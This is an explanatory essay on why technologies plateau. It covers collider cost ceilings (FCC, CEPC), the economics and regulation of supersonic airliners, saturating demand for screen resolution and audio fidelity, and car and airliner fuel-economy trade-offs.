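CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring with two stages. An electron collider, FCC-ee, would study the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at the LHC in 2012. A proton collider, FCC-hh, would later replace it in the same tunnel.

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates the cost of the FCC-ee collider at 14.02 billion Swiss francs, or 15.32 billion with four experiments. Civil engineering accounts for 6.16 billion, most of which better accelerator technology cannot reduce. The estimate excludes staff, and reaching the highest planned energy would cost another 1.26 billion. Scientific American's *New Plan for Particle Physics Megaproject Leaves out Funding Details* reports that CERN could cover 65 percent of construction from its existing budget, which leaves more than 5 billion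 francs to come from other sources. Private donors have pledged €860 million, according to Improve the News.

On 22 May 2026 CERN's Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names FCC-ee as the preferred next machine, but it did not approve construction. CERN's management must now develop a funding plan so that the Council can decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). In October 2026 WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described the upcoming negotiations over about €16 billion as difficult. If the Council agrees, construction would start in the 2030s and FCC-ee would open in the mid-to-late 2040s.

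FCC-hh would cost another 18.8 billion francs and open in 2072 at the earliest. CERN has cut the collider's planned energy from 100 to 85 TeV, mostly because of uncertainty about magnets, according to Physics World. Arduini and colleagues estimate that FCC-hh could start in the mid-2050s if CERN skipped the electron stage and had enough resources.

China's Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) is a similar machine with a 100-kilometre ring. Zhang (2025) gives a budget of about $5 billion, less than a third of the FCC-ee estimate, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Even at that price, China left it out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. Fabiola Gianotti, then head of CERN, told the Taipei Times (2025) that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had preferred a smaller, lower-energy collider. CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) reports that the CEPC team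 plans to apply again in 2030 unless CERN approves the FCC first. In slides, Lou (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that they can no longer achieve their goal of a working machine before 2040.

### The arithmetic of a cost ceiling

Suppose the next step costs C now, the cost of a step grows by a factor g each year, and nobody will pay more than B. The trend reaches the ceiling after

ln(B/C) / ln(g) years

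Shiltsev's rough cost model, which is good to within a factor of two, makes the cost of an accelerator's components rise with the square root of collision energy. On the Livingston trend, energy grows 5.7-fold per decade, so cost grows about 2.4-fold, or 9 percent a year. Take $10 billion for the LHC and Shiltsev's assumed ceiling of three times that:

ln(3) / ln(1.09) ≈ 13 years

If a collider programme had kept to the trend from 2009, the LHC's first year, it would have reached the ceiling around 2022, with a machine of about 125 TeV.

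Doubling the budget adds only ln(2)/ln(1.09), or eight years. If costs double every year, as they might for AI training runs, doubling the budget adds just one year. If the budget grows by a factor h each year, g/h replaces g in the formula. With budgets growing 2 percent a year, the 13 years become about 17.

Collider builders reach the limit of their funding sooner than companies that sell to millions of people. A chip factory might cost $20 billion, but if it makes 500 million chips, that comes to $40 per chip. Its owner can also start with a smaller factory and pay for the next one from sales. A few governments have to commit almost the whole price of a collider before it produces any collisions, because even a ring that is 90 percent complete can't produce them. FCC-ee would cost about $1.4 billion a year for 12 years. Shiltsev estimates that the world's budget for high-energy physics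 is around $4 billion a year, and that spending on a single accelerator usually peaks at $0.2 to $0.5 billion a year.

A company that makes millions of units also learns to make them more cheaply, while the world builds a collider of this size about once in a generation. Some learning does happen within each project, because a large ring needs more than a thousand similar magnets. Shiltsev estimates that using existing accelerators to feed the ring can also save up to a third of the total cost.

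### Ways around the ceiling

Stronger magnets allow higher-energy beams in the same tunnel. The LHC's niobium-titanium magnets run at 8.3 tesla, and the 14 tesla planned for FCC-hh is close to the current limit for niobium-tin. High-temperature superconductors might reach 20 tesla or more, which would raise FCC-hh to about 120 TeV. But at these energies even protons radiate noticeably. Lamont and colleagues put the radiated power at 7.3 kilowatts per ring for the upgraded LHC and 1,200 kilowatts for the 85 TeV FCC-hh design. At 120 TeV and the same beam current, it would be about four times the 85 TeV figure, and the cooling system would have to remove that heat from a very cold machine.

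Muons offer a larger saving. They are about 207 times as heavy as electrons, so they radiate nearly two billion times less. A muon also puts all its energy into a collision, whereas a proton's energy is split among its quarks and gluons, so typically only a seventh to a tenth of it is available. A 10 TeV muon collider could therefore compete with a proton collider of 70 to 100 TeV. A task force of accelerator experts, whose figures Shiltsev reproduces, estimated $12–18 billion for the muon collider and $30–50 billion for a 100 TeV proton ring.

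A muon collider is difficult to build because a muon at rest decays in about two millionths of a second. Engineers have to gather muons into a narrow beam and accelerate them before they decay. An experiment in Britain showed in 2020 that passing muons through an absorber cools the beam, making it more compact, but a collider needs far more cooling, in all directions at once. Arduini and colleagues judge that the muon collider is not yet mature enough for them to be confident it would work, so its cost estimate is also weak.

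Plasma accelerators could make straight colliders much shorter. A laser or particle beam drives a wave through ionised gas, and the wave accelerates electrons. The best metal cavities add about 100 million electronvolts per metre, while plasma experiments have achieved on the order of 10 billion electronvolts per metre. In 2019 a team at Berkeley accelerated electrons to 7.8 billion electronvolts in 20 centimetres.

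A collider would have to chain many such stages together. If each stage adds 5 GeV, a 15 TeV collider needs 1,500 of them for each beam. Even if every stage passes on 99.9 percent of its electrons, only 22 percent reach the end. The task force's estimates for 15 TeV plasma colliders range from $18 billion to $80 billion, so despite being short, they could cost more than the proton ring they are meant to replace.

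### Is money really the constraint?

Some physicists and critics question what a new collider would discover. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that the masses of known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A step from 1 to 10 TeV should then reveal about as much as a step from 10 to 100 TeV. If so, decades of exponential growth in collider energy brought only steady progress in physics. In Shiltsev's model, each tenfold increase in energy costs about three times as much as the last, so the cost per discovery rises even if each increase reveals just as much.

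The expected scientific return may also have fallen. Physicists had strong reasons to think that the LHC would find the Higgs boson or something in its place, but they have no comparable target at 100 TeV. In Scientific American's report, John Womersley, a former British delegate to CERN's Council, compared the two-stage FCC plan to a "70-year mortgage". Some physicists think a smaller, straight collider could do the first stage's work for less.

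Cost is still the better-supported explanation. Demand isn't saturated, because physicists still want higher energies and CERN's strategy keeps a proton collider as the long-term goal. The SSC lost its majority in Congress as its price doubled, while the scientific case changed little. But expected discoveries also help determine how much governments will pay. If the LHC had found signs of new particles just beyond its reach, governments might well have accepted a higher price.

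Approving FCC-ee in 2028 would not end the plateau in collision energy. Its collisions would have less than 3 percent of the energy of the LHC's, so under CERN's timetable the LHC would keep the energy record until at least 2072.

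## Supersonic airliners: fuel, noise law and too few buyers

The cruise speed of airliners has been flat for longer than collision energy, even though airlines, unlike collider builders, have millions of paying customers. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 and cruised at about Mach 0.8, or 80 percent of the speed of sound. The 747 of 1970 cruised at about Mach 0.85, and so does today's 787. Airliners generally fly at 550 to 600 miles per hour, according to *Supersonic Flight*, a page from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Only two airliners, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde, have been much faster. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at Mach 2.

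Fuel use, the law on sonic booms and a shortage of passengers could each explain why nothing has replaced them.

### Why flying faster than sound takes more fuel

Pressure waves travel ahead of a subsonic aircraft, so the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above Mach 1 the waves cannot get ahead, and the air changes direction suddenly, in shock waves. Embry-Riddle's *Supersonic Flight Vehicles* explains that this sudden compression is irreversible and wastes energy, producing wave drag. Shocks appear even when the aircraft is flying below Mach 1, because air speeds up as it passes over a wing. On most airliners drag climbs steeply somewhere above Mach 0.85, and airlines cruise just below that point.

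The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the standard measure of how efficiently an aircraft flies. In level flight lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17 needs one tonne of thrust for every 17 tonnes it weighs. Küchemann, in *Aircraft Shapes and Their Aerodynamics for Flight at Supersonic Speeds*, gave a rule for what counts as a good ratio on a flight of transatlantic length at Mach number M:

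L/D = 4(M + 3)/M

Küchemann's rule gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3, or 18 if extended down to Mach 0.85. A faster aircraft can manage with a lower ratio because a jet engine burns roughly the same amount of fuel per hour for a given thrust at any speed, and the faster aircraft covers more distance in that hour. Küchemann offered the formula as a rough guide, and it isn't a hard limit.

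Küchemann also worked out the best shape for the aircraft. Wave drag falls as an aircraft gets longer, while the drag from producing lift falls as its wingspan increases. At Mach 2, the best compromise is a wingspan about two fifths of the aircraft's length. Concorde had almost exactly these proportions. A 747's wingspan is about twice as large relative to its length.

The fuel needed to move one tonne of aircraft one kilometre follows from L/D and the efficiency of the engines. Without engine losses, the job takes 9.81 megajoules divided by L/D. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 43 megajoules, so

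fuel per tonne-kilometre = 0.228 kg / (L/D × engine efficiency)

The table applies this to an early 747 and to Concorde, with approximate values for each.

| | Boeing 747 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed | Mach 0.85 | Mach 2 |
| L/D from Küchemann's rule | 18 | 10 |
| Actual L/D | 17 | 7 |
| Engine efficiency | 33% | 40% |
| Fuel per tonne-kilometre | 41 g | 81 g |
| Take-off mass per seat | 0.9 t | 1.85 t |
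| Fuel per seat-kilometre | 37 g | 150 g |

Concorde's engines were the more efficient ones, because air rushing into an intake at Mach 2 arrives already highly compressed. That made up for only part of the drag, and each tonne of Concorde still needed twice as much fuel as each tonne of 747. The slender body had little room for passengers, and the fuel itself took up about half the take-off mass. At 100 kilograms per passenger, a full cabin was only 5 percent of the take-off mass, against 11 percent for the 747. The two disadvantages multiply, so Concorde needed about four times as much fuel per seat. (Using take-off mass overstates the fuel for both aircraft, which get lighter as they fly, but it hardly affects the comparison.)

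Better aerodynamics would reduce the fuel use of supersonic airliners, but not to the subsonic level. A new airliner with Küchemann's lift-to-drag ratio of 10 at Mach 2 and engines as efficient as Concorde's would use 57 grams of fuel per tonne-kilometre. Subsonic airliners have also improved, and one with a ratio of 20 and an engine efficiency of 38 percent uses 30 grams.

### Seventy options and fourteen aircraft

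By the early 1970s airlines held options on more than 70 Concordes, which reserved places in the production queue but did not commit them to buy. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on 31 January 1973. Pan Am said Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-body jets, so fares would have to be much higher. Most of the other airlines followed. Concorde had already lost its two most important American customers when the price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and early 1974, which made its fuel use far more expensive.

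British and French factories built 20 Concordes, including prototypes. Only 14 entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned. The two governments paid for the development and never recovered the money.

Concorde entered service in January 1976, flying from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. New York's airport authority kept it out until a court case ended in late 1977, after which the New York routes became the most successful. Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford (2018), in *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft*, report that British Airways filled up to 73 percent of its seats between London and New York in the first months, while flights to Bahrain and Caracas did far worse. By the mid-1980s British Airways and Air France had dropped most of their other scheduled Concorde routes. British Airways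 made an operating profit on what remained, partly because it did not have to repay the development costs. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, a fall in demand and rising maintenance costs.

The Tu-144 did much worse. It made 102 commercial flights before the Soviet Union withdrew it from service in 1978.

The United States had planned a larger airliner than either. Boeing's final design, the 2707-300, was to carry 234 passengers at Mach 2.7, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 aircraft. The government was paying most of the development cost. Opponents in Congress objected to the expense, the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House voted to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46. Boeing did not continue with its own money.

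### What four hours are worth

Concorde flew between London and New York in about three and a half hours, 53 percent less than the roughly seven and a half hours a subsonic airliner takes. If a passenger also spends four hours getting to the airport, waiting, passing through border control and reaching the final destination, the whole journey falls from 11.5 hours to 7.5, a saving of 35 percent.

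The faster ticket is worth buying if an hour saved is worth more to the traveller than

extra fare / hours saved

In Concorde's last years a return ticket cost around $12,000. If a subsonic business-class ticket cost $7,000, the traveller paid an extra $5,000 to save eight hours, or about $600 an hour. Someone who would otherwise have bought a $600 economy ticket paid about $1,400 an hour. Few people value their time that highly, though some employers do.

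Timetables reduced the benefit further. British Airways flew Concorde to New York at most twice a day, while subsonic flights left throughout the day, so a passenger who had to wait four hours for the next Concorde saved no time. From 2000 British Airways also fitted business class with flat beds, which made a shorter flight less valuable because travellers mind an hour asleep much less than an hour awake in a seat.

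### Five times the fuel, or two?

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, wants to build a successor. Its 2018 design had 55 seats and was to fly at Mach 2.2. Kharina and colleagues, two of whom worked at the International Council on Clean Transportation (a research organisation), modelled this design and estimated that it would burn 5 to 7 times as much fuel per passenger as new subsonic airliners on the same routes. Depending on their assumptions, the figure ranged from 3 times as much as for a subsonic business-class seat to 9 times as much as for an economy seat on a route with a refuelling stop.

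The same calculation as for Concorde gives a similar result. Boom's design weighed 77 tonnes at take-off, or 1.4 tonnes per seat. An Airbus A321LR, one of the aircraft in the comparison, weighs up to 97 tonnes and has about 200 seats, or roughly 0.5 tonnes per seat. With about three times the mass per seat and twice the fuel per tonne, the supersonic design would burn about six times as much fuel per seat. Kharina and colleagues also assumed that airlines would fill 60 percent of supersonic seats and 80 percent of subsonic economy seats, which raises the ratio per passenger. But they accepted most of Boom's figures and thought their results were probably optimistic.

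Boom Supersonic's *Supersonic Air Travel Fuel Consumption* (2022) puts the figure at 2 to 3 times. By then the company had changed the design, now named Overture, to 65 seats and Mach 1.7. Boom mainly objects that the ICCT compared a cabin of business-class seats with an average that includes economy class. It also prefers its own performance data, which it checked in wind tunnels, to the ICCT's model of an unfinished aircraft.

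Boom and the ICCT disagree mostly about which subsonic seat to compare with. Boom calculates that subsonic airliners use 0.014 gallons per mile for an average seat and 0.037 for a premium one, 2.6 times as much. Multiplying Boom's estimate of 2 to 3 times the fuel of a premium seat by 2.6 gives about 5 to 8 times the fuel of an average seat, close to the ICCT's range. When Kharina and colleagues compared their modelled aircraft with business class alone, they got 3 to 4 times the fuel. The premium seat is the better comparison for judging whether an airline could make money, since business travellers are the likely customers. The right comparison for climate effects depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

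Fuel alone would not have made Boom's plan unprofitable. At the 2018 fuel price of $700 a tonne, Kharina and colleagues estimated that fuel for a return trip between San Francisco and Tokyo would cost about $1,400 per supersonic passenger, compared with $360 in subsonic business class and $180 in economy. Boom planned to charge $3,200 each way, so fuel would take 22 percent of the return fare, which is about the share of an airline's costs that fuel normally makes up. But the airline would be much more exposed to the oil price. If the fuel price doubled, the return fare would have to rise by $1,400 on the supersonic flight and $360 in business class to cover the increase.

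Boom also points out that early jets used about three times as much fuel per seat as the piston-engined airliners they replaced, and airlines bought them anyway. Jets took 30 years of engine improvements to catch up. The comparison is a fair reminder that passengers will pay for speed, but it is weaker as a forecast for supersonic airliners, because better engines will not eliminate wave drag and because the early jets soon carried far more passengers than the aircraft they replaced.

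### The ban and its proposed replacement

Shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft merge as they travel down, and people on the ground under the whole flight path hear a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance with 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day.

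In 1970 the FAA proposed a ban on civil flights faster than Mach 1 over the United States, and it adopted the ban in 1973. Exceptions require special authorisation, which the FAA grants only for research and testing. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the aim was to prevent sonic booms, but researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level, so the agency restricted speed instead. In 1978 it also prohibited aircraft at sea from causing booms that reach the coast, but supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal.

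An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency's July 2026 proposal would let an operator fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot and the operator first showed the FAA how it would stay within that limit. According to CEI, a think tank that supports repeal, Concorde's boom measured 1.94 pounds per square foot at Mach 2, which is about 18 times the proposed limit.

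An aircraft can meet the limit by flying at a speed where the boom bends back up. Sound travels faster in warm air. As the shock wave descends from cold air into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and the wave turns gradually away from the ground. This is Mach cutoff, and it works as long as the aircraft moves more slowly than sound travels near the ground. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second at cruising height and 340 at the surface, so in still air the highest usable speed is

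340 / 295 ≈ Mach 1.15

Wind, temperature and mountains change the figure along the route, so the crew would need good weather data and software to stay below it. Boom demonstrated the technique with its small test aircraft, the XB-1, on 10 February 2025. A faint rumble reaches the ground, which NASA's researchers compared to background street noise. The FAA chose 0.11 as the level at which only these faint remnants were left, based on NASA's measurements of such flights and a 1980 study of distant Concorde booms in New England.

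NASA's X-59 instead uses a long, thin shape to keep the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a thump rather than a boom. Aerospace America likens it to a car door closing 20 feet away. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 (Sampson, 2026, *FAA sets out noise-based certification path for supersonic flight over the US*) and first exceeded Mach 1 in early June 2026. The FAA's proposal would still forbid this kind of flight wherever the thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the agency wants more research first.

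Acousticians disagree about the limit. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America that pressure alone cannot show how annoying a flight will be. Victor Sparrow of Pennsylvania State University thought the limit would probably protect the public until better data are available. Two booms with the same peak pressure can sound different if the pressure rises more suddenly in one. Many specialists prefer perceived level, which weights frequencies roughly as the ear does, although Loubeau (2023) of NASA notes that it works less well for people indoors. De Vries (2026), in *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*, reports that international noise experts considered about 70 measures in 2014 and set peak pressure aside early. If the FAA later changes the measure, manufacturers may have designed their aircraft to the wrong one.

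The environmental law group Earthjustice and the Sierra Club want to keep the ban because of the noise and emissions. They say supersonic aircraft burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary ones. That figure matches a 2022 ICCT estimate for fuel per seat, so Boom's objection about comparing different classes applies to it too.

The public could comment on the FAA's proposed rule until 17 August 2026, and the agency had not issued a final rule by 27 August. It aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, along with a second rule on noise during take-off, landing and supersonic cruise. It expects no manufacturer to apply for approval of a new design on the basis of the first rule alone. In July, DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) noted that a bill on supersonic flight was also awaiting Senate action.

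### Which constraint was binding?

The timing suggests that the ban was not the main cause. Congress ended the Boeing project two years before the FAA adopted the rule, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options about two months before it. Sonic booms still influenced both decisions, since airlines had known about the proposed ban since 1970 and fear of booms helped turn Congress against the project.

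Routes over the ocean are better evidence. Concorde could legally fly at Mach 2 nearly all the way from London to New York, one of the world's richest air routes, yet the two airlines that flew it never needed more than 14 aircraft. No manufacturer built a successor for the Atlantic in the following decades. The Tu-144 is weaker evidence because it was so unreliable that it might have failed under any law, but it did fail even though Soviet authorities let it fly supersonically over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata.

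The ban on overland flights could still have prevented a new design by making the market too small to pay for one. Suppose a supersonic airliner costs $15 billion to develop. That adds $150 million to the price of each aircraft if 100 are sold, but only $25 million if 600 are sold. If allowing flights over land raised sales from 100 to 600, the ban would matter a great deal, even though it never applied over the Atlantic. But sales would rise that much only if many travellers paid the higher fare on overland routes, and experience on ocean routes gives little reason to expect that.

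High fuel use and a small market were probably the main obstacles to supersonic airliners, and they reinforced each other. Fuel raised fares, high fares kept passenger numbers low, and the development cost had to be spread over a small fleet. The cost ceiling was low because few buyers gained enough from the extra speed, and the ban on supersonic flight over land lowered it further.

### If only the ban went

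Under the FAA's proposal, an airliner using Mach cutoff could cross the United States at about Mach 1.15. The flight from New York to Los Angeles, about 3,975 kilometres, would take 3.3 hours at that speed, compared with 4.4 hours at Mach 0.85. If the traveller also spends a total of four hours on the ground at the two ends, the whole journey is 13 percent shorter. Overture's full speed of Mach 1.7 would cut the flight to 2.2 hours and the journey by 26 percent, but at that speed an ordinary supersonic aircraft's boom would be far above the limit when it reached the ground. A quiet shape like that of the X-59 might eventually allow that speed, if regulators accept the thump it makes. The UN's aviation agency does not expect to finish a standard for such aircraft until 2031, and other countries have their own bans.

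Overture would therefore still have to earn most of its revenue on ocean routes, where supersonic airliners have always been allowed to fly at full speed. Boom reported orders and options for 130 aircraft in 2022. Concorde's history is a reason to discount the options, since airlines once held more than 70 for Concorde and no airline outside Britain and France bought one. Firm orders with large deposits, for ocean routes at fares that cover the fuel, would be much stronger evidence that the plateau is ending than a change in the law.

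## Satisfied demand and engineering effort moved to another measure

Concorde saved its passengers about four hours on each Atlantic crossing, and few travellers would pay the fare. All fast vehicles have a version of this problem, because a trip of distance D at speed v takes

time = D / v

Doubling the speed saves D/(2v), and doubling it again saves only D/(4v). Each doubling saves half as much time as the one before, while its cost usually rises. At a given air density, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and so does the energy a vehicle spends on pushing air aside over each kilometre. For a trip of 600 kilometres, with energy in multiples of the slowest trip's:

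| Speed (km/h) | Trip time (hours) | Hours saved by the last doubling | Energy against drag | Extra energy per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | – | 1 | – |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 64 | 32 |
| 800 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 256 | 256 |

An hour saved costs eight times as much energy after each doubling. Suppose an hour is worth w to the traveller and the energy for each kilometre costs kv². The total cost of the trip, D(w/v + kv²), is lowest at

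v = (w / 2k)^(1/3)

The traveller's time would have to become eight times as valuable to justify going twice as fast. Airliners avoid part of the cost of higher speed by flying in thin air, but each equal increase in speed still saves them less time than the one before.

Demand for speed also saturates gradually outside travel. A 5-gigabyte film takes 67 minutes to download at 10 megabits per second, 7 minutes at 100 and 40 seconds at 1,000. The first tenfold increase saves an hour and the second saves six minutes.

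### Screens and recorded sound

With screens, the human eye sets a more definite saturation point. What matters is the number of pixels in each degree of the viewer's field of vision, which depends on the viewing distance as well as the screen:

pixels per degree ≈ 0.0175 × pixels across × distance / screen width

Display makers have long treated 60 pixels per degree as the limit of what the eye can resolve, a figure based on the eye-test standard for normal vision. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) measured the limit directly by sliding a display towards and away from viewers. They found an average of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Some people see finer detail than these averages, and according to the University of Cambridge, the team also modelled what a display would need to satisfy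 95 percent of the population.

A 65-inch television is about 1.44 metres wide. A high-definition picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a 4K picture 3,840 and an 8K picture 7,680. By the formula, high definition reaches 94 pixels per degree at a distance of 4 metres, and 4K reaches it at 2 metres. An average viewer on a sofa 2.5 metres away can therefore see the benefit of 4K over high definition, but not of 8K over 4K. On a 100-inch set, 8K helps within about 3 metres, which is consistent with Advanced Television's view that 8K worked best on screens well over 80 inches.

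Buyers largely ignored 8K televisions. RedShark News reports that yearly shipments peaked at 386,600 sets in 2022, around a tenth of what forecasters had expected a few years earlier. By 2024, companies had sold 1.6 million 8K sets in nine years, while nearly a billion 4K sets were in use, according to *The TV industry finally concedes that the future may not be in 8K*. TCL, Sony and LG have stopped making 8K sets, leaving Samsung as the only mainstream manufacturer.

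Godwin (2026), in *Whatever happened to 8K TVs?*, points to two possible explanations besides saturation: there is virtually nothing to watch in 8K, and early sets were very expensive. But the price of a 65-inch Samsung model has fallen to about $2,500, and sales have fallen too. Films in 8K would probably have helped only buyers who had very large screens or sat very close to them. Saturation also partly explains the lack of content, since studios have little reason to pay for detail that their audience can't see.

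Recorded sound reached a similar point with the compact disc in 1982. A CD stores 44,100 samples of the sound wave per second, and a digital recording can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, in this case 22,050 hertz. Young people hear up to about 20,000 hertz, and older people less. Each sample has 16 bits, which sets the range between the loudest possible sound and the background noise:

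range ≈ 6.02 × 16 + 1.76 ≈ 98 decibels

A quiet living room has about 30 decibels of background noise. If the faintest sounds on a CD are just audible above it, the loudest reach about 128 decibels, which is close to the threshold of pain.

Two formats with higher sampling rates or more bits than the CD, Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio, appeared around 2000. In 2007 Brad Meyer and David Moran published a blind test in which listeners heard such recordings either directly or after a converter had reduced them to CD quality. The listeners identified the version correctly in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8 percent, about what guessing would produce. In 2016 Joshua Reiss combined 18 experiments with more than 12,000 trials and found that listeners answered correctly 52.3 percent of the time, and trained listeners around 60 percent. CD quality may therefore fall slightly short for a few people, but the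 difference is too small to support a mass market. In 2003 American record companies shipped about 1.3 million Super Audio CDs and roughly 750 million ordinary CDs. Many listeners were by then moving to MP3 files, which sounded worse than a CD but let them carry hundreds of albums in a pocket.

A new use can create demand for further improvement in a measure that was already good enough for older uses. Virtual-reality headsets spread their pixels over most of the wearer's field of view, which leaves few pixels per degree. UploadVR reports that affordable headsets have gone from 6 pixels per degree to 25 in just over a decade, and that one expensive model reaches 51 at the centre. A headset with a 100-degree view would need 9,400 pixels across for each eye to reach 94 pixels per degree, which is more than an 8K television has across its width.

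Television makers competed on brightness. According to *2026 TV Lineup*, the brightest sets announced for 2026 exceed 4,000 nits (a unit of screen brightness), with some advertised at 10,000, and buyers of expensive sets no longer need to think about brightness.

### Where the gains in American cars went

The best-documented case of redirected effort is the fuel economy of American cars. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, collected the fuel economy, weight, horsepower and torque (turning force) of nearly every car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 observations in all. The main equation is

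ln(mpg) = T + a ln(weight) + b ln(horsepower) + c ln(torque) + other features

where mpg is miles per US gallon and T takes a separate value for each year. The coefficients a, b and c describe the trade-off between fuel economy and the other metrics. T describes how far a vehicle of unchanged weight and power could go on a gallon as technology improved. The other features include the type of transmission and whether the engine burns diesel.

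| Change | Gain in fuel economy, cars | Gain in fuel economy, light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less weight | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 10% less horsepower | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% less torque | 0.5% (imprecise) | 3.0% |

If weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent by 2006, but it rose by 15 percent. For all new vehicles, the increase from 1980 to 2004 was less than 6.5 percent, because light trucks grew from about 20 percent of sales to 51 percent.

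The trade-offs account for most of the missing improvement. Between 1980 and 2006, the average car model on sale gained 123 percent in horsepower, 14 percent in weight and 46 percent in torque. By Knittel's estimates, the extra horsepower multiplied fuel economy by 0.81, the weight by 0.95 and the torque by 0.98, or about 0.755 together. A potential gain of 60 percent then shrinks to

1.60 × 0.755 ≈ 1.21

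or 21 percent, close to the 18.5 percent by which the fuel economy of those models rose.

Engineers had improved cars with fuel injection, extra valves, better transmissions and smoother bodies, and carmakers used most of that progress to sell faster and heavier vehicles. They had little reason to improve fuel economy instead, because the real price of petrol fell by 30 percent between 1980 and 2004 and the government had not raised the fuel-economy standard for cars since 1990. Gains in miles per gallon also have diminishing returns, as gains in speed do. Over 10,000 miles, doubling fuel economy from 15 to 30 mpg saves 333 gallons, but doubling it again to 60 saves only 167.

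Some of the estimated progress could reflect carmakers spending more on each vehicle. Knittel checked this by adding prices to the equation, which barely changed the results. Other methods of estimating the shift gave broadly similar figures. An earlier engineering study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling found a potential gain of 12 percent from 1987 to 2004, compared with the roughly 22 percent implied by Knittel's figures. Even the lower estimate supports the view that engineering effort moved to other measures, because actual fuel economy fell over those years.

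The US Environmental Protection Agency has followed new vehicles since 1975. Its figures are lower than Knittel's because they reflect real driving conditions. EPA (2026) gives these averages for cars and light trucks together:

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Horsepower | Weight (lb) | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19.2 | 104 | 3,228 | 15.6 |
| 1990 | 21.2 | 135 | 3,426 | 11.5 |
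| 2005 | 19.9 | 209 | 4,059 | 9.0 |
| 2015 | 24.6 | 229 | 4,035 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 258 | 4,354 | 7.5 |

Fuel economy fell to a low of 19.3 mpg in 2004. Petrol prices then rose, the government adopted tighter standards from 2007, and by 2024 fuel economy was 41 percent higher. Battery-electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles account for 1.7 mpg of that increase. Power and weight kept rising, by another 23 percent and 6 percent, but carmakers put much more of their progress into saving fuel than before.

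Excluding plug-in vehicles, fuel economy rose by about 33 percent over those 20 years, horsepower by 17 percent and weight by 4 percent. Combining these figures with the trade-offs Knittel estimated for cars suggests that technology improved by about 1.7 percent a year, compared with his average of 1.8 to 1.9 percent for 1980 to 2006. The comparison is rough because the trade-offs come from older cars and the fleet now contains far more SUVs. Still, it suggests that standards and prices mainly changed how carmakers used their technical progress and did little to speed it up.

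### Airliners: the same speed on less fuel

Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the Boeing 707, but they now use far less fuel. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) matched deliveries of new jets since 1960 to a computer model of each type and calculated the fuel each jet burns to carry a tonne of payload one kilometre. They counted each passenger with baggage as 100 kilograms, so for passenger jets the series closely follows fuel per occupied seat-kilometre. The last column shows the approximate level at the end of each period, calculated from their yearly changes.

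| Period | Yearly change in fuel per tonne-kilometre | New types entering service | Level (1970 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | +1.8% | 9 | 109 |
| 1975–79 | −0.9% | 8 | 104 |
| 1980–84 | −3.4% | 14 | 88 |
| 1985–89 | −2.1% | 21 | 79 |
| 1990–94 | −1.3% | 21 | 74 |
| 1995–99 | −0.2% | 32 | 73 |
| 2000–04 | +0.2% | 24 | 74 |
| 2005–09 | −1.5% | 26 | 69 |
| 2010–14 | −0.5% | 23 | 67 |
| 2015–19 | −3.5% | 17 | 56 |
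| 2020–24 | +0.4% | 4 | 57 |

Fuel use also fell quickly in the late 1960s, but the data for that decade cover less than half of the passenger jets delivered. From 1970 to 2024, fuel use fell by about 43 percent.

Redirected effort didn't cause the plateau in airliner speed the way it caused the plateau in fuel economy. Drag rises steeply just above today's cruising speeds, so an airliner maker that gave up all its fuel savings could have gained only a little speed without going supersonic. Engineers worked on saving fuel because that offered airlines a better return.

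### Testing for redirected effort

Knittel's method can be used more generally to test whether a trade-off frontier is still moving. The frontier is the set of best combinations of several metrics that manufacturers can offer at a given cost. An analyst collects data on many product models over many years, estimates how much of one metric designers give up for more of another, and checks whether the first metric would have improved with the others held fixed. If so, the frontier is still moving outward and engineers are using their gains to improve other metrics. If not, the slowdown is more fundamental.

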